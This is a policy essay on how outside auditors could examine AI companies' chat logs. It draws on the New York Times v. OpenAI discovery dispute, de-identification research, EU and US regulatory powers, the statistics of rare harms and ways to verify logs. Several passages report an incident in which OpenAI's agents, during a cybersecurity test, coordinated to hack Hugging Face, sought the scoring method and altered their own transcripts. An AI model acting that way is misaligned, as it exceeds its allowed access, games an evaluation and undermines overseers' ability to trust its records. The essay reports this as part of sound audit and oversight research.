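In January 2025 the news organisations asked the court to stop OpenAI from deleting relevant logs. OpenAI replied that it could not pick out only the conversations that mentioned their articles. On 13 May Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, ordered OpenAI to keep, from then on, all the output logs it would otherwise delete.

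The order therefore affected people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit and had deleted their chats. Willison pointed out in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the order also covered temporary chats and the API outputs of paying customers, which OpenAI had previously kept for only 30 days. District Judge Sidney Stein, who oversees the case, kept the order in place that June despite OpenAI's objections, according to Law360. The duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025.

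Auditors can't examine deleted logs, so some power to stop deletion is probably necessary. But a court or regulator could order a company to keep a random sample of each day's traffic instead of all of it. That would support most statistical estimates while still letting most users' deletions go through.

The order may also have preserved fewer logs than it was supposed to. In a July 2026 request for sanctions, the news organisations allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs after May 2025, that it had destroyed nearly all its API logs, and that it told them it didn't control its enterprise customers' logs (News Plaintiffs, 2026). If so, the court couldn't get much evidence about business use, even though it could punish OpenAI for withholding evidence.

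### From 1.4 billion conversations to 20 million

OpenAI compresses old conversations for storage and has to unpack them before it can search the text. Because there were billions of stored conversations, OpenAI and the news organisations agreed to use a sample but disagreed about its size. The news organisations proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025, later asked for 120 million, and eventually accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million.

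Sample size mattered because relevant conversations were rare. The news organisations estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations related to their content. If a random sample contains n relevant conversations, the 95% margin of error on the estimated rate is roughly 1.96/√n times that rate. The table applies this formula to the two sample sizes and, for comparison, to a sample of 1 million.

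| Sample size | Relevant conversations at 0.001% | Relevant conversations at 0.006% | Margin of error at 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 60 | ±62% |
| 20 million | 200 | 1,200 | ±14% |
| 120 million | 1,200 | 7,200 | ±6% |

A sample of 20 million conversations was therefore large enough for a useful estimate, but more than 19.99 million of them were unrelated to the news organisations' articles.

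In October 2025 OpenAI and the news organisations disagreed over who should search the sample. OpenAI offered to run agreed search terms and hand over only the matches, but the news organisations wanted all 20 million conversations.

In its objection, OpenAI (2025) argued that people use ChatGPT to write intimate letters, ask about their immigration status and manage their money, and that these people weren't in court to defend themselves. It pointed out that the news organisations had originally requested only logs related to their own content. It also relied on an appeals court ruling that protected thousands of wiretapped conversations from wholesale disclosure.

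Wang sided with the news organisations on 7 November and refused to reconsider on 2 December. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025), she found that OpenAI hadn't shown how users' privacy was at risk, given the de-identification and a protective order limiting use of the logs. Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026, and MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his finding that she had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance.

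Stein considered users' privacy interests weaker than those in the wiretap case, because users had voluntarily sent their messages to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business. That distinction is partly fair, but someone who tells a chatbot about a divorce hasn't agreed to share the details with a newspaper's lawyers. Stein also noted that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome way of getting evidence.

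The news organisations had good reason not to rely on OpenAI's search. A search for "New York Times" would miss an answer that repeated an article without naming the paper, and nobody outside OpenAI could have checked what it had missed.

Anthropic had already faced a similar order in May 2025, when a California court required it to produce a sample of 5 million records in a suit by music publishers. Wang cited that order, but OpenAI objected that Anthropic had volunteered the whole sample, so the California court never had to decide whether to force disclosure over a privacy objection.

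In the ChatGPT case, unlike the Ghanaian and Brazilian cases, private companies wanted the data, and some of them compete with ChatGPT for readers. An independent expert might have been a better recipient than either side.

### Nineteen billion redactions

The protective order gave users some protection after the logs left OpenAI. The news organisations can search all the conversations but can't copy or print anything unrelated to the case, according to OpenAI, as reported in Ars Technica's *News orgs win fight to access 20m ChatGPT logs*.

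OpenAI handed over the sample on 15 December 2025, after using an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions. Wang put the number of logs at 15.4 million, or more than 1,200 redactions per log, and called the result "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence, but the News Plaintiffs say it still hid some of their names and web addresses. Hiding those made it harder to find the conversations the lawsuit was about.

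The sample had also changed. The News Plaintiffs say OpenAI replaced more than a million of the conversations they had selected because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They say this was 10% of the sample, though these figures suggest about 9%. Replacing deleted conversations could bias the sample more than replacing random ones, because people who delete their chats may use ChatGPT differently from people who don't. The plaintiffs also say the changes left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up articles online.

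A program could have compared every ChatGPT answer with the news organisations' articles and reported how many answers shared, say, 50 consecutive words with an article. That count would have answered much of the original question without giving anyone a conversation to read. OPAL ran approved functions of this sort on phone records. But in May 2025 OpenAI's witness told the court that the company had no system for searching a large set of logs this way and that building one would be very costly.

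According to News Plaintiffs, the same witness admitted under oath in April 2026 that OpenAI could search its logs. He also said OpenAI had already compiled and de-identified two collections, of 78 million and 10 million conversations. The larger one dated from June 2023, before the lawsuit. Much of his testimony is blacked out in the public filing, and OpenAI disputes the plaintiffs' account, so it isn't clear whether the company misled the court. Even so, the dispute shows a practical problem with query-based access, which is that outsiders rely on the company to tell them which questions its system can answer and may have no way to check.

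The news organisations also had trouble with remote access. In 2024 OpenAI set up what the court called a "sandbox" in San Francisco, where the organisations' lawyers and experts could search its training data on laptops it provided. They reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They also said that OpenAI had refused to install some of their software, stopped running searches, and later erased their programs and results from one machine. OpenAI may have an innocent explanation for each problem, but an auditor working on a company's computers would want a written right to install tools and keep results.

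On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the two larger collections as well. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026) quotes her instruction that the two sides agree on how to de-identify them. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) explains that these conversations predate a filter OpenAI introduced to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text. In May OpenAI said the larger collection had been available to the news organisations for inspection since April 2025, although OpenAI had spent months opposing its release.

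On 9 July the news organisations asked the court to sanction OpenAI by barring it from relying on the 20 million conversations and telling the jury that the logs contain, or would have shown, substantial copying. OpenAI replied in August that the news organisations were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). At the start of November 2026 the parties were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which could settle claims without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). There was no public ruling on sanctions either.

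### Finding people in transcripts without names

Both judges assumed that de-identification, together with the protective order, would keep users safe. Two studies from 2026 suggest that de-identification protects them only partly.

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that an AI system had conducted with professionals about their use of AI. Anthropic had removed some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tried to identify participants among the 125 scientists interviewed. A language model picked out 24 interviews that mentioned published work. A second model, which could search the web, then looked for publications that matched each interview and gave each match a confidence rating.

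The model matched seven interviews to publications with very high confidence, and Li accepted six of the matches after comparing the interviews with the publications by hand. Those six are a quarter of the interviews Li tried, or about 5% of all the scientists' interviews. Some of the publications were dissertations, which have only one author and so identify the interviewee. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

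A match to a paper with several authors narrows the search but doesn't show which author gave the interview, and Li didn't confirm the identities with the participants. Scientists are also unusually easy to identify because they publish detailed descriptions of their work, and the interviewer had asked them to describe a recent project from start to finish. Most ChatGPT users have no such public record. But Li's seventh match seemed to involve a paper still under review, so someone who can't be identified from an interview today may become identifiable once their paper is published.

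Li asked Anthropic to take the data down and seek participants' consent again. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and called the redactions "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". That answer wouldn't work in the New York case, because ChatGPT's users never agreed to give their conversations to the news organisations.

In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested tools that companies use to remove identifying details from text. They took 100 profiles from US census data and added invented direct identifiers, such as names and phone numbers. They then used a language model to write each person into a medical appointment, a chatbot conversation or a meeting transcript. After each tool had cleaned the text, another model tried to recover the person's details. The attempt succeeded if the model recovered a direct identifier,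 or enough other facts to narrow the search to fewer than five people in the US.

The table shows how often the attack succeeded, depending on how the text gave the person's details.

| Tool | Stated plainly | Stated in an unusual form | Only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Microsoft's Azure tool | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's instructions | 26% | 58% | 19% |
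| Microsoft's Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Average of the tools tested | 44% | 69% | 28% |

The Azure tool protected people best, but it often removed harmless text too. OpenAI's first set of redactions had the same fault on a much larger scale. GPT-4.1 left more of the text intact but did much worse when people wrote personal details in slang or odd formats, as they often do in chats.

Longer conversations are riskier because the tool has more chances to miss something. In a separate test with one plainly stated direct identifier per text, the best tool missed 1%. If it missed each identifier independently at that rate, a conversation with five would have about a 5% chance of leaking at least one (1 − 0.99⁵). Across 20 million conversations with one identifier each, it would miss about 200,000 identifiers.

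The benchmark can't show what share of real ChatGPT users someone could identify, because Krčo and colleagues deliberately chose people with unusual combinations of facts and made sure the text mentioned those facts. With 100 profiles, a figure such as 26% also has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The test didn't include OpenAI's own tool. An iterative method cut the success rate for plainly stated details to 2% when it was given all the details to look for, but the rate rose to 44% when it was given only some of them.

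A de-identified transcript should therefore count as a raw record, and anyone who receives one should be legally barred from trying to identify the user. The protective order in New York may well have protected users more than the redactions did.

### What EU regulators can demand

Regulators can request information without a lawsuit, but most of their powers predate AI chatbots or focus on companies' paperwork. The table compares the main powers in the EU and the US.

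| Power | Who may use it | Does it reach conversations? | Does the data stay with the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | European Commission | possibly, if needed to check compliance | the Act doesn't require it |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Commission, national coordinators, approved researchers | yes, for designated services | a coordinator can require a secure environment |
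| GDPR, Article 58 | data protection authorities | yes, if needed for their tasks | optional, since they can inspect on site |
| FTC orders and investigative demands | US Federal Trade Commission | possibly, though orders often seek written answers | optional, since the FTC can ask for computed figures |
| California's SB 53 | state emergency office and attorney general | no, it requires reports and published policies | yes, in practice |

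Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand technical documentation from companies that provide general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can also demand any other information it needs to check compliance. This could include conversations, but the Commission would have to tie the request to one of the company's duties, such as tracking and reporting serious incidents.

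If that information isn't enough, Article 92 allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate the model itself or through independent experts appointed by the Commission. The Commission can request access through an API or ask for the source code. An evaluation can show how a model responds to a dangerous request, but not how many users have made one. If a company refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers date only from 2 August 2026, so there is little practice to judge them by.

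The Act deals with logs more directly for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers of these systems must keep automatically generated logs for at least six months and give national authorities access on request. But a general chatbot doesn't usually count as high-risk. The required logs also cover events that help trace how a system behaved, which needn't include whole conversations. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for uses such as hiring until as late as December 2027.

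The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines, gives outsiders more access to data. Article 40 requires the largest services to give the Commission, or the coordinator in the country where they are based, the data needed to check compliance. The coordinator can also order a service to give approved researchers access to its data so they can study risks to society. These researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and show that they can keep the data secure.

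Detailed rules for these researchers took effect in October 2025. They let the coordinator decide how researchers get access, such as through a secure environment instead of a copy of the data. This is close to the remote access that Flowminder had in Ghana, except that a public authority can compel the company to provide it. The company can still ask for changes if access would endanger trade secrets or security.

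These duties apply only to services that the Commission has designated as having more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly users there for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025, and the Commission said that autumn that it was assessing whether to designate ChatGPT. A designation limited to search could leave out the conversations about illness, work and relationships that researchers might most want to study.

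Designated services must also pay for a yearly independent audit. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act gives the auditors access to all relevant data and premises, so they could in principle examine logs. But the company chooses its auditor, who checks compliance with the Act rather than the model's general safety.

In January 2026 the Commission used the same law to preserve evidence about a chatbot, ordering the social network X to keep internal documents and data relating to Grok, its built-in chatbot, until the end of the year. The order resembles Wang's first, though it targeted the company's internal material and gave no outsider a right to read users' chats.

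Data protection authorities have the clearest right to see conversations. Article 58 of the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, lets them obtain any personal data they need for their tasks, carry out audits, and enter a company's premises to inspect its equipment. An authority could use these powers to check whether OpenAI had deleted a user's chats, which aggregate figures couldn't prove. It couldn't use them to find out how often ChatGPT helps with cyberattacks, unless the question also concerned the handling of personal data.

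Italy's data protection authority has acted against AI companies several times, mainly by restricting their data processing. In March 2023 it temporarily barred OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, after a bug had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations. In January 2025 it asked the Chinese company DeepSeek what data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that EU law didn't apply to it, and the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. Such an order can protect people from a company that won't cooperate, but it doesn't give the authority access to the company's logs.

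The Data Act and the amended statistics law add little here, since they mainly concern emergencies, other public tasks and official statistics.

### What US regulators can demand

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US consumer protection law. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to answer questions in writing, even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Character Technologies, about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they process what users write, test for harm to children and use personal information from conversations.

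The FTC could use the same power to order each company to compute aggregates from its own logs. This would work like query-based access, except that the FTC wouldn't know which program the company had run. Deliberately false answers are a crime, but the threat of prosecution does little to prevent honest mistakes or to fix a classifier that misses most of the cases it is supposed to count.

If the FTC suspects a violation, it can issue a civil investigative demand for documents, written answers and testimony. It sent one to OpenAI in 2023, with questions about false statements concerning real people and the bug that had exposed chat titles. The FTC could also demand conversations, but the Stored Communications Act, a federal law from 1986, might require a warrant if courts treat chats like stored email.

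State laws on frontier AI require much less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes the largest developers publish their safety policies and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours. An incident report may describe what a user did, but neither law gives the state a general right to search the logs for incidents that the company missed or left out.

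Another Californian law, SB 243, comes closer to the mobile operators' approach. From July 2027, it will require companies that run companion chatbots to tell the state each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. The report must not contain any personal information. This protects people at a vulnerable moment, but a low number could mean either that few users were in crisis or that the chatbot failed to recognise them. The state won't receive the conversations that would show which explanation is correct.

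## What an auditor needs that aggregate answers do not give

A regulator who treats figures like California's yearly counts of crisis referrals as an audit relies on four premises:

1. Aggregates can answer the auditor's question.
2. The company computes the aggregates faithfully.
3. The logs it computes them from are complete.
4. The answers don't expose users.

If all four premises are true, an auditor can check a company's conduct without reading anyone's conversations. The main concern in the pandemic projects was exposing subscribers, and Google's work on formal guarantees and the attack on Clio have already tested whether aggregates of AI conversations protect users. The projects could mostly take the other three premises for granted, because health ministries wanted to know about crowds and operators had little to gain from misleading them. An auditor can't assume those three when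 looking for rare harms at a company with something to lose.

### A harm in 1 of 100,000 conversations

Suppose a model gives real help with a cyberattack in 1 of every 100,000 conversations. An auditor receives aggregates computed over a random sample of 250,000, about the size of each sample in Anthropic's pilot. On average, such a sample contains 2.5 harmful conversations. The probability that it contains exactly k of them is

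P(k) = e^(−2.5) × 2.5^k / k!

so there is an 8% chance that it contains none. Most samples contain between one and five, which any reasonable suppression threshold would hide. With a threshold of 50, the auditor would need a sample of about 6.2 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a figure at all.

This assumes that somebody can recognise every harmful conversation. In practice a classifier flags them, and if it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations, it adds about 250 false alarms to the sample. Even if it also catches every real case, only about 1% of the roughly 252 flagged conversations would be harmful. That total would easily pass the threshold, so the auditor would get a figure made up almost entirely of false alarms.

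A larger sample doesn't help, because the false alarms grow along with the real cases. The auditor could subtract the expected number of false alarms, but would need to know their rate very precisely. If the auditor assumes a rate of 0.10% and the true rate is 0.11%, every 100,000 conversations will produce 10 more false alarms than expected, which is ten times the number of real cases.

Changes over time are just as hard to see. A company might handle 100 million conversations a week and flag 1,000 that are harmful and 100,000 that are not. If it halved the number of harmful conversations, weekly flags would fall from about 101,000 to 100,500. Chance alone typically produces a difference of about 450 between two weeks, so the auditor couldn't tell whether anything had improved.

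A classifier with one false alarm per million harmless conversations would largely solve the problem, but someone would have to confirm that rate. If a test on n harmless conversations produces no false alarms, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. Confirming a rate of one in a million therefore takes about 3 million conversations already known to be harmless.

Aggregates are still useful for many other audit questions:

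| Audit question | Can aggregates answer it? |
|---|---|
| Is the share of conversations about health rising? | yes, because the groups are large |
| How long does the company take to act on a flagged account? | yes, with a median over thousands of accounts |
| What share of flagged requests did the model refuse? | yes, though many of the flags may be false alarms |
| Did the model help with one particular attack? | no, because it is a single case |
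| Are 12 accounts working together on malware? | no, because the threshold hides them and their conversations may look harmless one at a time |
| Did the company delete a particular user's chats? | no, because a total can't show what happened to one person's data |

Investigating a single incident can require close study of many transcripts. In the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test, three outside researchers spent six days in OpenAI's offices studying about 1,300 transcripts. Two were METR employees and one was from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

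A query system could have produced those two counts. But the investigators also learned from the agents' written reasoning that the agents seemed to be looking for information about how the test was scored, rather than its answers. Someone trying to prevent another attack would want to know that, but nobody would have thought to request a statistic on it beforehand. The records came from OpenAI's own agents, so reading them posed much less risk to privacy than reading users' chats would.

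### How Facebook left out half of its American users

Facebook's work with academics is a good test of whether outsiders can rely on a company's aggregates. Through a research consortium called Social Science One, Facebook gave them data on web links that users had shared publicly at least 100 times. The data included total views, clicks and shares, broken down by age, gender, country and political leaning. Facebook added differentially private noise to the totals and kept the individual records to itself, much as a mobile operator would.

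In September 2021 Facebook admitted that the US data it had given researchers left out about half of its US users. According to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021), the data covered only people who had engaged with enough political pages to reveal their leanings, although Facebook had said it covered everyone. Researchers had been using the data for about two years.

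Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher at the University of Urbino, discovered the error by comparing the dataset with figures on Facebook's most popular posts (Smith, 2021, *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers*). Facebook had published those figures in a transparency report that August, as Engadget's *Facebook has been giving misinformation researchers incomplete data* explains. Facebook apologised by email and in a call with 47 people, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* (2021). Without the August report, the error might have lasted much longer, because researchers who saw only noisy totals couldn't look up individual users and notice that some were missing.

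The error had made Facebook look worse. In an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated their analysis with the corrected data. Fake news accounted for 10% of clicks in the original dataset, 7% in the corrected one, and 2.5% in a representative sample from the research firm Nielsen.

Most of the remaining gap came from the 100-share threshold. People who see a fake story are more likely to share it publicly than people who see other links, so fake stories were more likely to pass the threshold. This documented privacy rule nearly tripled the apparent proportion of fake news, even after Facebook restored the missing users.

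The threshold also distorted trends. *Unexpected consequences of a simple threshold* examined monthly figures for 46 countries from 2017 to 2021 and found that very different countries had almost identical curves. It attributed this to changes in how Facebook ranked posts, which altered the chance that a link would reach 100 shares. Even trends in common topics are therefore reliable only if the product stays much the same. If an AI company began splitting long chats into shorter ones, more topics could pass a threshold even though people were asking the same things.

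It took two years and a lucky comparison to find Facebook's mistake, even though Facebook apparently gained nothing from it. An AI company under audit, unlike a mobile operator during the pandemic, may also have a motive to misreport, because its count of successful attacks might decide whether it pays a fine or can release its next model.

Such a company could lower its count without inventing any numbers. It could choose the version of its classifier that flags the least, count a week of related chats as one conversation, or leave a new product out of the logs. Each choice might have an innocent explanation, and an auditor who saw only the final count wouldn't know that the company had made it.

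Detecting dishonest answers is also harder than computing statistics from honest ones. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a developer who sometimes reported a classifier's response to a different input. The simulated auditor needed to see the classifier's internal calculations to catch this. Extra queries and computing power mattered more for estimating the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. The study used tiny models and artificial data, not usage logs, but its results suggest that an auditor who doubts a company's honesty can't make up for poor access by asking more questions.

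### Four ways to check the answers

An auditor can test whether a log is complete by planting records in it. The auditor's staff could pose as ordinary users, hold 300 conversations about bus timetables in a made-up village, and then ask the company's system how many conversations mention that village. The count includes no real users, so the system can answer without adding noise. An answer of 150 would mean that half the test records are missing. If the log omits a random 1% of conversations, the chance that it contains all 300 test records is about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰).

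Omissions are rarely random, though. Facebook's error would almost certainly have shown up with ten test accounts that had no interest in politics, but not with ten that followed political pages. Test accounts therefore need to vary in country, subscription, product and habits, and the company mustn't be able to recognise them. The auditor also has to run the test on the full log. If the system sampled one conversation in 400, the auditor would need about 120,000 test conversations to get 300 into the sample.

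Planted records can also measure how many harmful conversations a classifier misses. If it flags 160 of 200 realistic requests for help with an attack, it misses about 20%, with a margin of error of 6 percentage points. Reading ordinary conversations works poorly when the harm is rare. An auditor who read 3,000 unflagged conversations and found nothing could conclude only that fewer than 1 in 1,000 were harmful, and that limit is 100 times the rate of harm in the example. Since the attack on Clio also used planted conversations, the auditor should register its test records with a trusted third party beforehand, so that nobody can later pass off an attack as a test.

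A log commitment shows whether anyone has changed the records since a certain time. Every night, the company's system computes a hash of each conversation, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats until a single short code remains. The company gives the auditor this code and the day's total number of conversations. If anyone later adds, removes or edits a conversation, the log no longer produces the same code. To prove that one conversation was in a log of a million, the company needs to reveal only about 20 other hashes.

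This can work even if users delete their chats. The company mixes a random secret into each hash, and when a user deletes a chat, it erases the text and the secret but keeps the hash. Without the secret, nobody can guess a short message and check the guess against the hash. The nightly total also gives the auditor a denominator that would otherwise be lost when chats are deleted on schedule.

A commitment can't show that the log was complete or accurate when the company committed to it. In the Hugging Face case, some agents had altered small parts of their own transcripts before anyone collected them. Planted records partly solve this problem, because the auditor can ask for proof that Tuesday's code covers a test conversation from that day.

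Attested code is a program that runs in a trusted execution environment, where the processor can prove which program ran but not what data it used. To check the data, the program can recompute the hash of the day's log and stop if it differs from the one the auditor holds. The auditor then knows that the agreed program analysed the log exactly as it stood when that hash was first computed. Combining attestation with a daily hash closes much of the gap left by OPAL's signatures.

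This is still hard on a large scale. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which the non-profit OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute used protected processors for evaluations, but only on small systems that weren't in public use. For usage logs, the environment would also have to run a language model that reads every conversation. Google's Recorder does this with a small model and short transcripts.

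Somebody has to read conversations to find out whether the classifier's labels are correct, because none of these methods shows that. Once the company has committed to its log, the auditor picks entries at random, and the company's software removes identifying details. The auditor's staff read the redacted transcripts in a secure room and take away only their tallies. At five minutes per conversation, two people could read all 252 flagged conversations from the earlier example in about a day and a half, and they would probably find the two or three real cases.

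The auditor has to choose which records to examine. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, it added a larger set of 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. METR says the larger set greatly strengthened the report. OpenAI deserves credit for providing it, but an auditor shouldn't have to depend on a company's goodwill for a complete set.

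| Method | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Planted test records | the system finds and counts conversations like the test ones | that it treats users unlike the test accounts in the same way |
| Log commitment | nobody has changed the log since the company committed to it | that the log was complete at that time |
| Attested code | the agreed program ran on the committed log | that the program's labels are correct |
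| Random checks in a secure room | how often the labels are wrong | how many rare cases the classifier missed |

An auditor can also check the logs against billing records without reading the logs' contents. Many API customers pay by the token, so the tokens a company bills for in May should match those in May's logs, after allowing for zero-retention contracts. Like Giglietto's comparison, this check uses two sets of figures that the company produced for different purposes. It doesn't work for consumers who pay a flat fee or nothing. For them, an auditor might compare the logs with the company's use of computing power, which Brundage and colleagues want auditors to track for other reasons.

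### More detail for a stated reason

Commitments, planted records and billing checks reveal nothing about real users, so an auditor could use them all the time. Access to users' data could then depend on how much the auditor needs to know. One possible scheme has four tiers:

| Tier | What the auditor sees | Reason the auditor has to give |
|---|---|---|
| Standing figures | noisy counts, shares and response times, which the company also publishes | none |
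| Auditor's own queries | more exact answers from attested programs, which the auditor keeps confidential | a question that the standing figures can't answer |
| Secure room | a limited number of redacted transcripts | doubt about the labels, or a harm too rare to count |
| Named case | the full records of particular accounts | evidence of a specific incident, which a court or data protection authority has accepted |

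Suppose the standing figures show 252 conversations flagged as cyberattacks. The auditor asks how many came from accounts with earlier flags and is told 30. That number doesn't show whether the flags are correct, which is the reason the auditor gives for reading all 252 in the secure room. Three of the flags turn out to be correct, and in one of those conversations the model seems to have written working code for an attack on a hospital. The auditor then asks a court for that account's full records. The company has opened one person's history, and no one has read the other 249,748 conversations in the sample.

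Neither the company nor the auditor should decide whether a reason for reading transcripts is good enough. An independent official could rule within a few days and later publish how many transcripts the auditor had read and why. This would give users a public record of how often outsiders read people's conversations, which neither OPAL nor Anthropic's pilot offered.

The weakness of the scheme is that an auditor can't give a reason to look for a problem nobody suspects. Facebook's researchers had no particular reason to think half the users were missing. The auditor should therefore be allowed to read a small number of randomly chosen transcripts each year, perhaps 500, without giving a reason. Fixing that number would also discourage auditors from treating the stated reason as a formality.

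### The access levels proposed in 2026

Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, now runs AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, he and his colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels cover a company's whole operation, so the logs in their definitions include more than users' chats.

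| Level | Length of audit | Access to logs | What auditors still have to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | usually a few weeks | none specified | what the company tells them is largely true |
| AAL-2 | months | samples | the samples are representative, and the company isn't actively deceiving them |
| AAL-3 | several years | detailed logs, with cryptographic evidence of where they came from | the monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
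| AAL-4 | continuous | tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure | nobody has compromised the hardware supply chain or found an entirely new way to cheat |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They very roughly estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the upper two levels. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought AAL-4 might be possible by late 2027 with enough investment.

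The AALs measure how sure an auditor can be, whereas the tiers above limit how much of users' data an auditor sees, so their steps come in a different order. Under the AALs, auditors receive samples of logs at the second level, but tamper-evident logging comes only at the fourth. For users' conversations, starting with tamper-evidence makes more sense, because a nightly code exposes nobody and makes every later sample more trustworthy. Producing a code for chat logs is also much easier than securing the records of every training run and data centre, as AAL-4 requires.

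They suggest that if a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do. This would strengthen any scheme, because a company that wouldn't allow checks in a secure room could keep its transcripts private but couldn't get a clean report.

Most of the other work on access concerns models rather than logs. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) define three levels of access, from sending a model questions to inspecting and retraining it. Many of the safeguards they collect from other industries would suit a secure room, such as screening staff, giving them accounts that expire automatically, and recording every file they open. They also warn that a company may lack the staff to run such arrangements.

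### Objections from users and companies

The rare-event problem also makes the secure room harder to defend to users. If only 1% of flags are correct, 99 of every 100 flagged conversations that an auditor reads are harmless. Many will come from security professionals, students or novelists. A random conversation would have a tiny chance of being read, but theirs would have a high chance because the classifier wrongly flagged them.

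Redaction reduces this harm but doesn't remove it, since the tools in RAT-Bench often left people identifiable. A second model could discard the most obvious false alarms before anyone reads them. If it cut 252 conversations to 30, far fewer people would lose their privacy, but it might discard one of the real cases. The auditor could measure that risk by planting records and checking whether the model discards them.

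Some users will object to outsiders reading their chats, however carefully they do it. That objection is reasonable when an auditor wants to know how people use a model, because aggregates can answer that question. It is weaker when the auditor wants to know whether the model helped someone attack a hospital, especially if the company's own staff already review flagged chats.

Companies worry more about their own secrets. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study supported by Google, list seven security risks of giving evaluators access. Several, such as model theft, hardly apply to an auditor who sees only chat logs. But stolen logins and access that continues after the work ends would be at least as dangerous for chat logs as for models. The study recommends giving evaluators only the data they need, for a limited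 time, which would protect users as well as the company.

Other precautions could undermine an audit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. Yet both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that evaluators working inside one company could take its secrets to a rival. One measure under discussion was having employees watch the evaluators work.

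Supervision is reasonable in a room where an evaluator could photograph a trade secret, but employees who watched an auditor write queries could learn which accounts were tests and which weaknesses the auditor suspected. Brundage and colleagues say that secure environments should prevent the company from observing or influencing tests. A guard who works for neither the company nor the auditor could check for phones and copied files without seeing the auditor's screen.

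Control over the final report is harder to settle. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general account of the investigation's scope and terms. METR wrote that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. It also admitted that awareness of the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. METR stood by its findings, and its openness makes the report more credible, but an auditor with a legal right to return wouldn't face the same pressure.

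Politicians and researchers have asked for firmer terms for audits. In a September letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Senator Blumenthal (2026) objected to reported restrictions on independent auditing of the agents' behaviour. The same month, a letter backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton set conditions for placing evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

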